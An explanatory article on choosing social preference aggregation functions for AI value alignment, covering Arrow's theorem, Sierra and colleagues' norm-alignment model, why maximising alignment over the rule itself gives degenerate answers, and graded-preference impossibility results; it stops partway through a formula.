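# Choosing a Social Preference Aggregation Function to Maximise Value Alignment

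## What does it mean to choose a social preference aggregation function?

A social preference aggregation function is a rule that combines the preferences of a group's members into one preference for the group. Every voting system contains such a rule, as does any procedure a government or committee uses to rank policies that help some people and hurt others. Social choice theory, the field that studies these rules, began with the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and took its modern form in 1951 with the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow.

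AI researchers came to preference aggregation through value alignment, the problem of making artificial systems act in accordance with human values. People hold different values, and people who share a value often disagree about what it requires, so "aligned with the group" has no definite meaning until something determines what the group prefers. Sierra, Osman and colleagues formulated the problem mathematically in *Value alignment* (2021), having first presented the formulation at a workshop in 2019. In their model, each agent (a person or a piece of software) has preferences over states of the world, norms such as tax rules affect which states come about, and a number measures how well the norms fit the preferences. They end by asking which aggregation function is optimal.

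### Profiles and rules

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide whether their town builds a park, a library or a pool. Ana ranks the park first, then the library, then the pool. Ben's order is library, pool, park, and Chloe's is pool, park, library. The list of these three rankings, one per agent, is a preference profile. An aggregation function (or aggregation rule) maps every such profile to a collective preference or, in some versions, only to a winning option.

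Ordinal preferences only rank the options, while cardinal preferences also show how strong each preference is. Suppose Ana prefers the park to the library with a strength of 0.9 on a scale from -1 to 1, while Ben prefers the library to the park with a strength of 0.1. Their preferences cancel out if a rule uses only rankings, but a rule that uses the numbers can favour the park. People disagree about whether a rule should use them, because Ana may just choose larger numbers than Ben for preferences of the same strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) recounts that Arrow allowed only rankings for a similar reason. He thought that adding one person's utility (roughly, satisfaction) to another's "seems to make no sense".

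The most familiar way to combine rankings is majority comparison, which takes the options two at a time. In the town, Ana and Chloe prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Chloe prefer the pool to the park. Each comparison has a two-to-one winner, but the results form a circle, so no option comes out best. Condorcet described this problem, called a majority cycle, in 1785.

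The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each option a score, which is the number of options each agent ranks below it, summed over all agents. With three options, an agent's favourite gets 2 points, the next option 1 and the last 0. In the town, every option gets 3 points in total, so the Borda count returns a three-way tie where majority comparison returned a cycle.

On other profiles, the usual rules produce different winners. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Boutilier give an example with eleven voters. Five rank A above B above C, four rank C above B above A, and two rank B above C above A. If only first places count, A wins with five. Under the Borda count, B wins with 13 points against 10 each for A and C. If voters instead mark the options they approve of, and the last two approve both B and C while everyone else approves only their favourite, C wins with six approvals. Majority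 comparison ranks B first and A last.

These are a few of a very large number of possible rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats an aggregation rule as a table, with a row for each possible profile and an entry in each row for the collective result. The definition doesn't require the entries to make sense. Three people who vote yes or no on one proposal can produce 8 profiles, so if the result may be yes, no or a tie, there are 3^8, or 6,561, possible rules. These include majority rule, dictatorship, under which one fixed person's vote always decides, and a rule that returns "no" however people vote. When three people rank three options without ties, there are 216 profiles and more than 10^168 ways to assign a collective ranking to every profile.

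Choosing from a set of that size requires a criterion. One approach is to list the properties an acceptable rule must have and see which rules have them all. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that with two options, only majority rule works for every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when voters change sides. With three or more options, there may be no rule with all the listed properties, as Arrow's theorem shows for one short list. The other approach is to give each rule a numerical score and choose the rule with the highest. Sierra and colleagues took this approach, using alignment as the score.

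### How the model measures alignment

The model builds the world from three sets: the states it can be in (S), the actions that agents can take (A), and the transitions (T), each leading from one state to another by way of an action. Computer scientists call such a structure a labelled transition system. Sierra and colleagues take a consequentialist view of values: what a value amounts to shows in the outcomes of the actions it favours. They can therefore express an agent's commitment to a value as preferences between states. For an agent α, a value v and a change from state s to state s′, the degree of preference is a number

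$$\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s') \in [-1,1].$$

The degree is positive if α prefers the new state with respect to v, negative if α prefers the old one, and 0 if α is indifferent. Someone who values equality between men and women would give a positive number to a change from unequal to equal pay. The definition doesn't require the degree for going from s′ back to s to be the negative of the degree for going from s to s′, and it allows one agent's preferences to run in a cycle. The input therefore includes the strength of each preference, which a ranking would not, but the preferences may not form a ranking.

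Norms enter as rules that govern behaviour and change what actions lead to. In a world without taxes, the action of receiving a salary moves a person from having x to having x plus the salary. Under a norm that taxes income at 20 per cent the same action leads elsewhere, to x plus 0.8 times the salary. Applying a norm n to every transition gives a "normative world", and the norm's alignment is the average degree of preference over the transitions on all the paths through that world:

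$$\mathsf{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}(S,A,T)=\frac{\sum_{p\in paths}\ \sum_{d=1}^{length(p)}\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\,p_F[d])}{\sum_{p\in paths} length(p)}$$

Here p is a path, a chain of transitions in which each starts where the previous one ended. The states before and after its d-th transition are p_I[d] and p_F[d]. If a norm allowed only one path, with two transitions, and the agent's degrees of preference for them were 0.4 and -0.2, the norm's alignment for that agent would be their average, 0.1.

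Most worlds have far too many paths to list, so the paper proposes drawing x random paths of length l and dividing the sum of the degrees by x times l. The relative alignment of two norms is the difference between their alignments.

Other work in this area tends to assume a function for how strongly each norm promotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* singles out the model of Sierra and colleagues as an exception, since it derives this strength from preferences over states. The paper acknowledges that the derivation gives every transition the same weight, as though all were equally likely. This is a limitation because real norms work largely by making some actions more likely than others.

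### Three taxes and four ideas of equality

Sierra and colleagues illustrate the model with the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players α and β each either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the cooperator gains nothing. A state of the world is a pair (x, y), where x and y are the total gains of α and β so far.

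The norms are three tax regimes. The first has no tax. The second, an incremental tax, takes nothing from gains of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9, leaving 0, 3, 3 and 4. The third, a fixed tax, takes a third of every gain, leaving 0, 2, 4 and 6. Under the incremental tax, each player ends up with 3 whether both cooperate or both defect. This would matter if the players responded to incentives, but in this example they choose at random from the available actions.

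The value at stake is equality, and the paper gives α four possible readings of it. Write D for the relative gap between the players, |x − y| / max{x, y}, and D′ for the same gap after the round. Write g for the share of α's holdings that came from the latest round, (x′ − x) / x′, and h for the same share for β. The degrees of preference are then:

- equality alone: D − D′
- equality together with own gain: (1 − D′) · g
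- gain relative to the other player: (g − h) / 2
- own gain alone: g

In an example round that starts at (12, 12), α cooperates and β defects. Without tax, the players end at (12, 21), and an α who cares only about equality gives this change a degree of -0.43. With the fixed tax, they end at (12, 18) and the degree is -0.33. With the incremental tax, they end at (12, 16) and the degree is -0.25. An α who cares only about its own gain gives 0 in all three cases because it gains nothing.

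The paper's wording and its formulas do not always match. It describes the reading based on relative gain as a preference for higher personal gain "only if equality is not lower", but the formula rewards getting ahead of the other player. If α defects untaxed against a cooperating β and the state moves from (12, 12) to (21, 12), the formula gives +0.21 even though equality has fallen.

Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of 10 rounds for each combination of norm, reading and available actions. The table gives the norms that α's preferences favour when one player always makes the same move and the other chooses at random.

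| α's reading of equality | α always cooperates | α always defects | β always cooperates | β always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | incremental | incremental | incremental | incremental |
| Equality together with own gain | all tie | all tie | all tie | incremental |
| Gain relative to the other player | all tie | all tie | all tie | incremental |
| Own gain alone | no tax, then fixed, then incremental | no tax and incremental; fixed level or behind | all tie | no tax and incremental, ahead of fixed |

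(In the original, the entry for an α who always defects and considers only their own gain has two conflicting symbols.) When both players choose at random, the paper reports that all three norms tie under every reading.

For an agent who cares only about equality, the incremental tax does best in all four columns because it leaves a smaller final gap. The formula helps to explain why the route taken does not matter. The gap after one round is the gap before the next, so when the degrees are added along a path, all the gaps cancel except the first and last.

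The ties call for more caution, because the paper reports only the order of the norms, not the size of the differences or the threshold below which it counts two norms as tied. It explains the tie under random play by saying that such play leads to an egalitarian society. That is true of expected gains, but on any single path one player usually earns more. The incremental tax reduces the gap from an unequal round from 9 to 4, but average earnings per round only from 4.5 to 2.5, so the gap relative to earnings should still be somewhat narrower with the tax.

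The results for the fixed tax are similarly puzzling. All four formulas depend only on ratios. If both players start with nothing, a tax of one third on every gain shrinks all holdings in the same proportion, so it must score exactly the same as no tax. Two entries in the bottom row of the table rank one above the other, so either the players began with some wealth, which the paper does not specify, or those differences are sampling noise. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) returns to the game, but starts both players at zero and replaces the preference formulas with ones less sensitive to the particular payoffs.

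None of this affects the main use of the example, which is to show that two citizens who both profess the value of equality can disagree completely about a norm. An α who always cooperates will rank the incremental tax best if equality means a smaller gap and worst if it means α's own gain. The model can't evaluate the norm for both citizens together until a rule combines their preferences.

### Two routes to a group preference

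With several agents and several values, a group preference has to combine degrees of preference across both. Sierra and colleagues name four functions for doing this in either order. In the first, a function p merges each agent's degrees of preference over the different values into a single degree, and f then merges these across agents. In the second, a function q merges the agents' degrees for each value, and g then merges the results across values. Both orders produce a degree of preference for the whole group with respect to all the values.

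If every function is the arithmetic mean, both routes give the same result, because each adds up all the numbers and divides by the number of agents times the number of values. With other functions, the routes can give different results. Suppose three agents judge the same change of state by two values, and their degrees of preference are (0.9, -0.3), (-0.3, 0.9) and (-0.3, -0.3). Averaging over the values for each agent first gives 0.3, 0.3 and -0.3. The median of these is 0.3, so the group approves of the change. Taking the median across agents for each value first gives -0.3 for both values. Their average is -0.3, so the group disapproves. The arithmetic mean would have given 0.1 by either route.

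The result reverses because two of the agents each have one strong reason in favour, but not the same one. If each agent's values are merged first, the strong reason can outweigh that agent's weak objection. Merging across agents one value at a time leaves each strong reason in a minority, so it does not affect the median. A group that uses medians therefore has to settle the order of the steps as well as the rule, because the order can decide the outcome.

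Even when both steps use averages, the order of aggregation can change the result if agents weigh the values differently, as they commonly do. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for inferring from an agent's choices how that agent combines values, and gives as an example the function 2x + y, which counts one value twice as heavily as the other. Suppose one agent weighs two values 2 to 1 and holds degrees (0.6, 0), while another weighs them 1 to 2 and holds (0, 0.6). Each agent's weighted average is 0.4, so the group's mean is also 0.4. Averaging across the agents first gives 0.3 for each value, and any weighted average of those is 0.3. This order loses the agents' own priorities because it merges their judgements before applying their weights.

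Most work that builds on the model assumes a particular aggregation rule. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, take arithmetic means over both values and agents, though they note that the choice between methods, such as a utilitarian and an egalitarian one, can strongly affect the result. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, search for the best tax rules in a simulated society and combine two values, equality and fairness, by multiplying their scores (with a negative sign if both scores are negative). They call this a demanding position. For example, a state that scores 0.8 on equality and -0.1 on fairness gets -0.08 from the product but 0.35 from the mean, so the two rules disagree on whether the state is good. Combining the value systems of many people has drawn little attention. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado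 and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, list it as the last of three tasks, after identifying the relevant values and estimating how each person interprets and ranks them, and they knew of only one earlier line of work that had addressed it.

### The open question

Sierra and colleagues close their paper with optimisation problems for a setting in which all the agents' preferences, and the alignment of each norm for each agent, are already known. They ask which set of norms is best aligned with a given group, the problem that Montes and Sierra later took up, and which subset of agents is best aligned with given norms. Then they turn to the rule itself and ask how to compute

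$$f^{*}=\arg\max_{f\in F}\ \mathsf{Algn}^{G'}_{N,V}\big(f\{\mathsf{Prf}^{\alpha}_{V}\}_{\alpha\in G}\big).$$

The function f* is the one in the set F that gives the greatest alignment between the norms N and the group, with respect to the values V. The G′ seems to be left over from the question about subsets of agents, since f combines the preferences of the agents in G. For each transition that can occur under the norms, f turns these agents' degrees of preference into one collective degree. The group's alignment is the average of these collective degrees over the sampled paths.

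The choice of f can change that average greatly even when the norms and the preferences stay the same. Suppose there are two agents and two transitions, and one agent's degrees are 1 and -1 while the other's are -1 and 1. The norms have an alignment of 0 for each agent. If f is the mean, the group's alignment is also 0, because in general the mean makes the group's alignment equal to the average of its members' alignments. If f takes the lower of the two degrees at each transition, the group's alignment is -1, the worst possible value.

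The question also differs from Arrow's because it takes the preference profile and the norms as given. Arrow wanted a rule that people could adopt before learning anyone's preferences and that would work for every possible profile. In the formula above, f* is the best rule for one particular profile and set of norms, so a change in either may call for a different f*.

The remaining unknown is F, the set of candidate functions, which Sierra and colleagues use in the formula without defining. They list no properties that its members must have, and they leave defining the aggregation functions to future work. They also do not say whether F contains only some of the functions from lists of degrees to the interval from -1 to 1, or all of them, which would make the maximisation trivial.

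## What happens if alignment is maximised exactly as the question asks?

Taken literally, the question about f* is easy to answer, but none of the answers is useful. Depending on what F contains, the best rule does not depend on anyone's preferences, always matches the preference of the most enthusiastic agent, or makes one agent a dictator. Sierra and colleagues do not solve the maximisation, and later papers, such as those by Barez and Torr and by Montes and Sierra, fix the rule in advance. There appears to be no published solution, so the one below is newly derived from the model's definitions.

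### Solving for f*

Suppose the norms lead to M transitions, and write x_t for the list of degrees of preference, one per agent, at transition t. The group's alignment under f is

$$A(f)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} f(x_t).$$

The transitions and the degrees are fixed, so only f can vary.

In this example, a norm in Ana, Ben and Chloe's town leads to two equally common changes of state. Each of them has already merged their values into one degree of preference per change. The table gives these degrees, followed by the collective degrees under several rules.

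| | First change | Second change | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ben | -0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chloe | -0.9 | 0.1 | -0.4 |
| Equal mean | -0.17 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Median | -0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Best weighted average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Highest individual degree | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If F contains every function, the rule that maximises alignment is the one that returns 1 whatever anyone prefers, because no collective degree can exceed 1. This rule would give a perfect score even to a norm that all three people hated.

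One remedy is to require the collective degree to lie between the lowest and highest individual degrees. The rule that maximises alignment then takes the highest degree at each transition, and the group's alignment is 0.7. This is higher than any member's alignment because the rule uses Ana's degree for the first transition and Ben's for the second.

Suppose instead that F contains only weighted averages, in which agent i has a weight w_i and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Averaging over the transitions gives

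$$A(f)=\sum_i w_i A_i,$$

where A_i is agent i's own alignment with the norms. The expression is linear in the weights, so moving weight from a less aligned agent to a more aligned one always raises the total. Moving 0.1 of the weight from Chloe to Ana, for instance, adds 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.1. The gains stop only when Ana has all the weight and has become a dictator. If the norm had exactly the opposite effects, so that every degree changed sign, Chloe would be the dictator instead.

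Requiring equal weights would leave only the equal mean, so there would be nothing to maximise. A larger set of rules can still have the same problem, even under fairly strict conditions. Suppose f must stay between the lowest and highest degrees, treat all agents alike, never fall when someone's degree rises, and change sign when every degree does. These conditions exclude dictatorship and the highest-degree rule but allow both the mean and the median.

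From lowest to highest, the degrees for the first change are -0.9, -0.4 and 0.8. With their signs reversed they are -0.8, 0.4 and 0.9, which is higher in every position. Under the conditions on f, the collective degree for the reversed list can't be lower than the original collective degree and must also be its negative, so the original must be 0 or less. The second change can get at most 0.6, so the average of the two is at most 0.3.

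One rule that reaches 0.3 returns the highest degree when everyone approves of a change, the lowest when everyone disapproves, and 0 otherwise. This rule achieves higher alignment than the mean and the median because it exaggerates the town's approval of the second change.

### Why the score misleads

Choosing f to maximise alignment is a problem because f both defines what the group prefers and determines the score used to rank the candidates for f. If f is fixed, a norm with a higher score fits the same collective preference better. But a higher score obtained by changing f may only mean that the new function turns the same opinions into a larger number.

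The search therefore favours aggregation rules under which the existing norms score well. If the town then used its f* to choose new norms, whoever had been happiest with the old ones would make the choice, at least when F contains only weighted averages.

Less extreme sets of candidates also lead to odd results. Much of the work on combining people's values uses a family of rules that minimise a measure of distance from everyone's preferences. A parameter p, the consensus exponent, sets how much weight large disagreements get. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off. They treat the choice between them as a matter of policy.

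When the rule combines three single numbers, p = 1 gives the median, p = 2 the mean, and p = ∞ the midpoint between the lowest and the highest. In the town, their alignment scores are 0.0, 0.1 and 0.15, so maximising alignment selects the Rawlsian rule (p = ∞). If every degree changes sign, the scores become 0.0, -0.1 and -0.15, and it selects the utilitarian rule (p = 1) instead. The choice therefore depends on whether the town likes its current norm, which should hardly affect the case for protecting the worst off.

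### Judging the norms that a rule selects

A natural fix is to judge a rule by its results. The group uses f to select norms, and each agent then assesses how well those norms align with its own values, without using f. The constant rule loses its advantage because it gives all norms the same score, so the group can't use it to choose between them.

This produces a list of scores, one per agent, and comparing two lists usually requires weighing one agent's gain against another's loss. A welfare function combines the agents' scores into one number that measures the collective good.

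Montes and Sierra's tax simulation shows how much can depend on the welfare function. It has 200 agents, 10 of whom try to evade tax. Equality is high when the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is low. Fairness is high when many evaders end up in the poorest fifth. A search algorithm looked for the best tax rules under each of four objectives. The scores for these two values can stand in for the scores of two agents who each care about only one of them.

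| Objective of the search | Equality | Fairness | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality alone | 0.95 | -0.28 | 0.67 | -0.28 |
| Fairness alone | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.53 | 0.60 |
| Product of equality and fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.59 | 0.71 |
| Lower of the two alignments | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

No row is better than another on both values. A welfare function that adds the scores ranks the tax rules found with the product highest, while one that uses only the lower score ranks those in the last row highest. The gap between 0.71 and 0.74 may be partly sampling error, since the estimates come from 500 simulated paths, but the two welfare functions would still rank two sets of norms with exactly these scores differently.

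Both functions also assume that the agents' numbers are comparable. If the agent who cares about fairness expressed the same preferences in numbers half as large, the lower score would be highest for the tax rules optimised for fairness alone, at 0.47.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) avoids this difficulty. It studies how to choose a policy (a plan that determines an AI system's actions) for many people, each of whom can rank all the policies by how much they value them. It strongly favours methods whose result stays the same if someone's values are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, so it adapts voting rules and fairness guarantees from the theory of rankings. This protects the result from arbitrary scales, but it also rules out comparing how much different people care.

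Suppose, however, that the numbers are comparable, that the group has agreed on a welfare function W, and that it knows every agent's alignment with every set of norms, as Sierra and colleagues assume. It can then choose

$$N^{*}=\arg\max_{N'\subseteq N} W\big(A_1(N'),\ldots,A_n(N')\big)$$

without using f at all. By definition, no aggregation function can select norms with a higher W than N*. The equal mean selects equally good ones if W is the average, since the two then give every set of norms the same score.

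Other rules can do worse, even when they seem to match the welfare function. Taking the lowest degree at each transition can fail to protect the worst-off member. In the earlier example, it gave a group alignment of -1 although both agents' own alignments were 0. Another set of norms that made every degree -0.5 would score -0.5 under this rule, so the group would choose it even though both agents are worse aligned with it. This happens because, as Montes and Sierra point out, taking the minimum before averaging is not generally the same as taking it afterwards. In the last row of the table, they average first.

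With full information, then, an aggregation function adds nothing to a welfare function. The choice of aggregation function matters when information is limited, for example when people reveal only their rankings, misreport them, or must agree on an aggregation function before they know which norms will be proposed. Some aggregation functions can then achieve more welfare than others from what people report.

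### The regress

The repair replaces the choice of f with the choice of W. But W has the same form as f, since it also takes one number per agent and returns a single number. Members of the group may disagree about W, with some wanting to add the scores and others wanting to raise the lowest score. The group then needs another rule to combine their views, and another standard to choose that rule.

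Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a similar argument about AI systems that follow people's collective judgement because nobody has settled the moral questions. They think this only relocates the moral commitments, because someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats equal weighting, consensus and helping the worst off as different moral priorities. It suggests that in high-stakes settings the choice of rule may need public or institutional justification as well as good predictive performance.

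*Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, by Trevorrow and Ajmeri, is the closest published follow-up on which rule to use, and it faces the regress directly. Its method uses the agents' views on ethical principles to determine p, which earlier methods left to the designer. Combining those views also requires a value of p, so the method combines them repeatedly, starting from p = 1 and adding 0.1 each time until the result changes by less than 0.005. It then averages all the results and adopts the p whose result is closest to that average. Trevorrow and Ajmeri admit that this is "not a completely unbiased method", since the stopping threshold affects how much influence low values of p have.

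*Choosing a Social Preference Aggregation Function to Maximise Value Alignment* tested the method on answers to the 2016 European Social Survey, treating each country as one agent. A country counted as more egalitarian the more its respondents agreed that a fair society has small differences in living standards. The method arrived at p = 2.5. One alternative, p = 2.2, was calculated without using views on principles. It is the point where the collective result becomes closer to the egalitarian extreme than to the utilitarian one.

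When each country voted for the result closest to its own values, p = 2.5 won with 10 of 23 votes, against 7 for p = 2.2. But p = 2.2 had the smaller median distance between a country's values and the result, at 0.062 against 0.114. The alternative also won the most votes in seven of eight further tests with invented views on principles. The experiment doesn't establish which method is best, because the answer depends on the measure of success.

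The regress of choosing a rule to choose a rule, and so on, is sometimes harmless. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) examines cases in which every rule at every level ultimately leads to the same outcome. When the outcomes differ, a group needs some standard that it accepts without a further vote.

### Standards from outside the maximisation

One candidate is the agents' own choice of rule, if that choice is stable. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study constitutions that a society would not vote to change under their own procedures. But stability doesn't make a rule attractive. Dictatorship can pass such a test, and *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) identifies conditions under which only dictatorship passes.

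Another standard is closeness to individual preferences. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose comparing decisions. When residents vote on how to spend a public budget, the projects chosen under the collective value system should be as similar as possible to those chosen under each resident's own values. This bases the score on something outside the rule, but the group still has to choose a measure of similarity and decide how to weigh one large divergence against several small ones.

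The choice of measure can also favour a particular method. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues give each agent a utility that falls with the squared distance between an agreement and the agent's own judgements, and falls faster for values that matter more to that agent. Their method maximises the sum of these utilities within each group of like-minded agents. They report much higher utilities than existing methods achieve, but some of that advantage arises because the existing methods optimise something else.

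Welfare is a third candidate, and it requires the comparability already described. Instead of using a score, a group can list axioms, which are properties that an acceptable rule must have. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) surveys work that uses axioms to find when methods for training AI on human feedback violate desirable properties.

Even a short list of axioms can be impossible to satisfy. Baum and Slavkovik give four minimal conditions for combining morally relevant values into one. Two of them are that a single value must come out unchanged and that adding a morally positive value must always raise the result. A simple sum satisfies all four conditions if the scale has no upper limit. On their example scale of -1 to 1, no function can satisfy even those two, because a single value of 1 must come out as 1, and adding another positive value would have to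 raise the result above 1.

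## What does Arrow's theorem rule out here?

Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known conflict between axioms, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. It does not cover a rule that averages degrees of preference, because that rule uses more than rankings. But the majority cycle, the difficulty behind the theorem, can reappear in the averages unless each agent's degrees of preference are consistent with one another in a way that Sierra and colleagues do not require.

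### What Arrow proved

In Arrow's setting, a finite group of agents ranks a fixed set of options, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Arrow's conditions on the aggregation rule in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is complete, so it compares any two options, and transitive, so if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
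- Unanimity: if every agent strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's comparison of x and y depends only on how each agent compares x and y.
- No dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preferences the group always shares.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that meets the four conditions other than non-dictatorship is a dictatorship, so no rule meets all five.

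With two options, majority rule meets every condition. With three, the only condition it can fail is that the result must be an ordering, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If three agents rank three options without ties, this happens in just 12 of the 216 profiles. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that also produces an ordering for those 12 profiles must violate one of the other conditions.

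*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a four-step proof. The proof starts with a rule that meets every condition except, perhaps, the ban on dictators.

1. If every agent ranks some option b either first or last, the group must also rank b first or last. Otherwise the group would rank some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some option c. Now let every agent put c above a. Since b is at the top or bottom of each ranking, nobody has to change how b compares with a or c. By independence, the group's comparisons with b stay the same, so by transitivity a is still at least as high as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, so unanimity requires the opposite.
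2. Start with b last in every ranking, so that the group ranks it last too. Let the agents move b to the top of their rankings one at a time. When all have done so, the group ranks b first, so some agent's move must be the first to lift b off the bottom. By step 1, b then jumps straight to the top. Call this agent pivotal.
3. The pivotal agent decides between any two other options, a and c. Let this agent rank a above b and b above c. Agents who moved earlier keep b at the top, the rest keep it at the bottom, and all of them order a and c as they like. Everyone compares a with b as they did just before the pivotal move, when the group had b last, so the group puts a above b. Everyone compares b with c as they did just after it, when the group had b first, so the group puts b above c. By transitivity, the group puts a above c, even if everyone else disagrees. By independence, it does so whenever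 the pivotal agent prefers a to c.
4. That leaves comparisons involving b. Repeating the argument with c in place of b produces an agent who decides between a and b. But in step 2 the pivotal agent changed the group's comparison of a and b while everyone else stood still, so nobody else can be the one who decides it. The pivotal agent is therefore a dictator.

The proof compares the rule's results across many profiles, most of which a real group will never face. The f* of Sierra and colleagues is the best rule for one known profile, so the proof does not apply to it. Economists once disputed whether a theory of welfare needs more than one profile. In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single profile. They replaced independence with the condition that if the agents' preferences between x and y follow the same pattern as those between z and w, the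 group must treat both pairs alike. This condition prevents a rule from using anything but rankings, so these theorems do not cover rules that use degrees of preference either. Arrow's theorem still applies to a group that uses only rankings and wants to keep its rule when people change their minds.

*Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) proves that, under unanimity and independence, the collective ranking at every profile matches some agent's ranking, and no agent with a different ranking can change it alone. With finitely many agents, as in a town, that agent must be the same at every profile and is therefore a dictator. With infinitely many agents, there may be no individual dictator.

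### Three agents with utilities

The following profile gives each agent's utility for three options.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | B, C, A |
| Agent 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | C, A, B |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | B, A, C |

The agents rank A, B and C as Ana, Ben and Chloe ranked the park, the library and the pool, so majorities again prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A rule that uses only these rankings and treats all agents and all options alike cannot put any option ahead. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, held by different agents. So a rule that put A above B would also have to put B above C and C above A.

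Summing the utilities breaks the deadlock and ranks B first. Two agents prefer A to B, but by only 0.1 and 0.6, while agent 2 prefers B to A by 1.

Degrees of preference can carry the same information. Let an agent's degree of preference for a change from x to y be the utility of y minus the utility of x. The table shows these degrees for three changes that together lead back to the start, followed by three ways to combine the degrees.

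| Change | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean | Mean if degrees are only +1 or -1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | -0.1 | 1 | -0.6 | 0.10 | -0.33 | -0.1 |
| B to C | -0.9 | -0.8 | 1 | -0.23 | -0.33 | -0.8 |
| C to A | 1 | -0.2 | -0.4 | 0.13 | -0.33 | -0.2 |

The mean ranks B above A, B above C and A above C, the same ranking the sums give. It also seems to meet Arrow's conditions. If every agent has a positive degree for a change, so does the group. The group's degree for a change between two options depends only on the agents' degrees for that change, and no agent is a dictator.

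There is no contradiction, because Arrow's independence condition is stricter. It requires the collective comparison of two options to stay the same whenever each agent's ranking of them stays the same, however strongly the agents feel. Suppose agent 2's utility for B falls from 1 to 0.5. No ranking changes, but the mean degree for moving from A to B falls from 0.10 to -0.07, so the group now prefers A. A rule that used only rankings would give the same result in both cases.

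Numerical preferences avoid Arrow's impossibility only if 0.1 means the same for one agent as for another. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains when utilities measure how strong each agent's preferences are but can't be compared between agents.

### How the cycle comes back

The mean gave a consistent ranking because each agent's degrees of preference were differences on one utility scale. Averaging these differences gives the difference between the options' average utilities, which are 0.53 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.40 for C. The collective preference therefore ranks the options by their average utilities, so it must be transitive.

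Degrees of only +1 and -1 lose this property. They show which option an agent prefers but not by how much, so averaging them amounts to majority comparison. In the table, the group then opposes all three changes, meaning it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Even one agent with inconsistent degrees can cause a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, each with degree 1. On a utility scale, the preference for A over C would have to be 2, but the model allows at most 1. Let two other agents have utilities of 0 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for C. The mean preference is then for A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 0.11.

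The following general test assumes that the degree for reversing a change is the negative of the degree for making it. If an agent's degrees are utility differences, they sum to 0 around any loop of options. If they don't sum to 0 around some loop of three options, adding two agents with consistent utilities can produce a collective cycle. The mean is therefore guaranteed to be transitive only if every agent's degrees pass the test. Of the four readings of equality in the tax example, only the formula for equality alone is a difference on one scale.

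Alignment can still be computed when the group's preferences form a cycle, but the score can be meaningless. Suppose a norm repeatedly moves the three agents from A to C, then to B, then back to A. Two of the three agents approve of each move, so with preference degrees of +1 and -1, the group's alignment is 0.33 even though the norm keeps returning them to where they started. With utility differences, the score for each full round is 0.

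The median has a similar problem even when the utilities are consistent. With an odd number of agents, the median degree has the same sign as the majority, so it can produce a cycle, as the last column of the table shows. Taking the median utility of each option instead gives 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C, which ranks them B, A, C. Options can also be ranked by their median grade, using grades such as "good" and "poor". This meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, but a closely related impossibility applies if people may use very different thresholds for the same grade.

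### Theorems for graded preferences

Other researchers have asked whether Arrow's result still holds when both individual and collective preferences are fuzzy, meaning that they come in degrees. Barrett, Pattanaik and Salles (1986) found that power can still be concentrated in similar ways. Dutta (1987) showed that the answer depends largely on how transitivity is defined.

A definition is necessary because a degree is not simply true or false. Let r(x, y) be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which x is at least as good as y. A general form of transitivity requires

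$$r(x,z)\ \geq\ r(x,y) * r(y,z),$$

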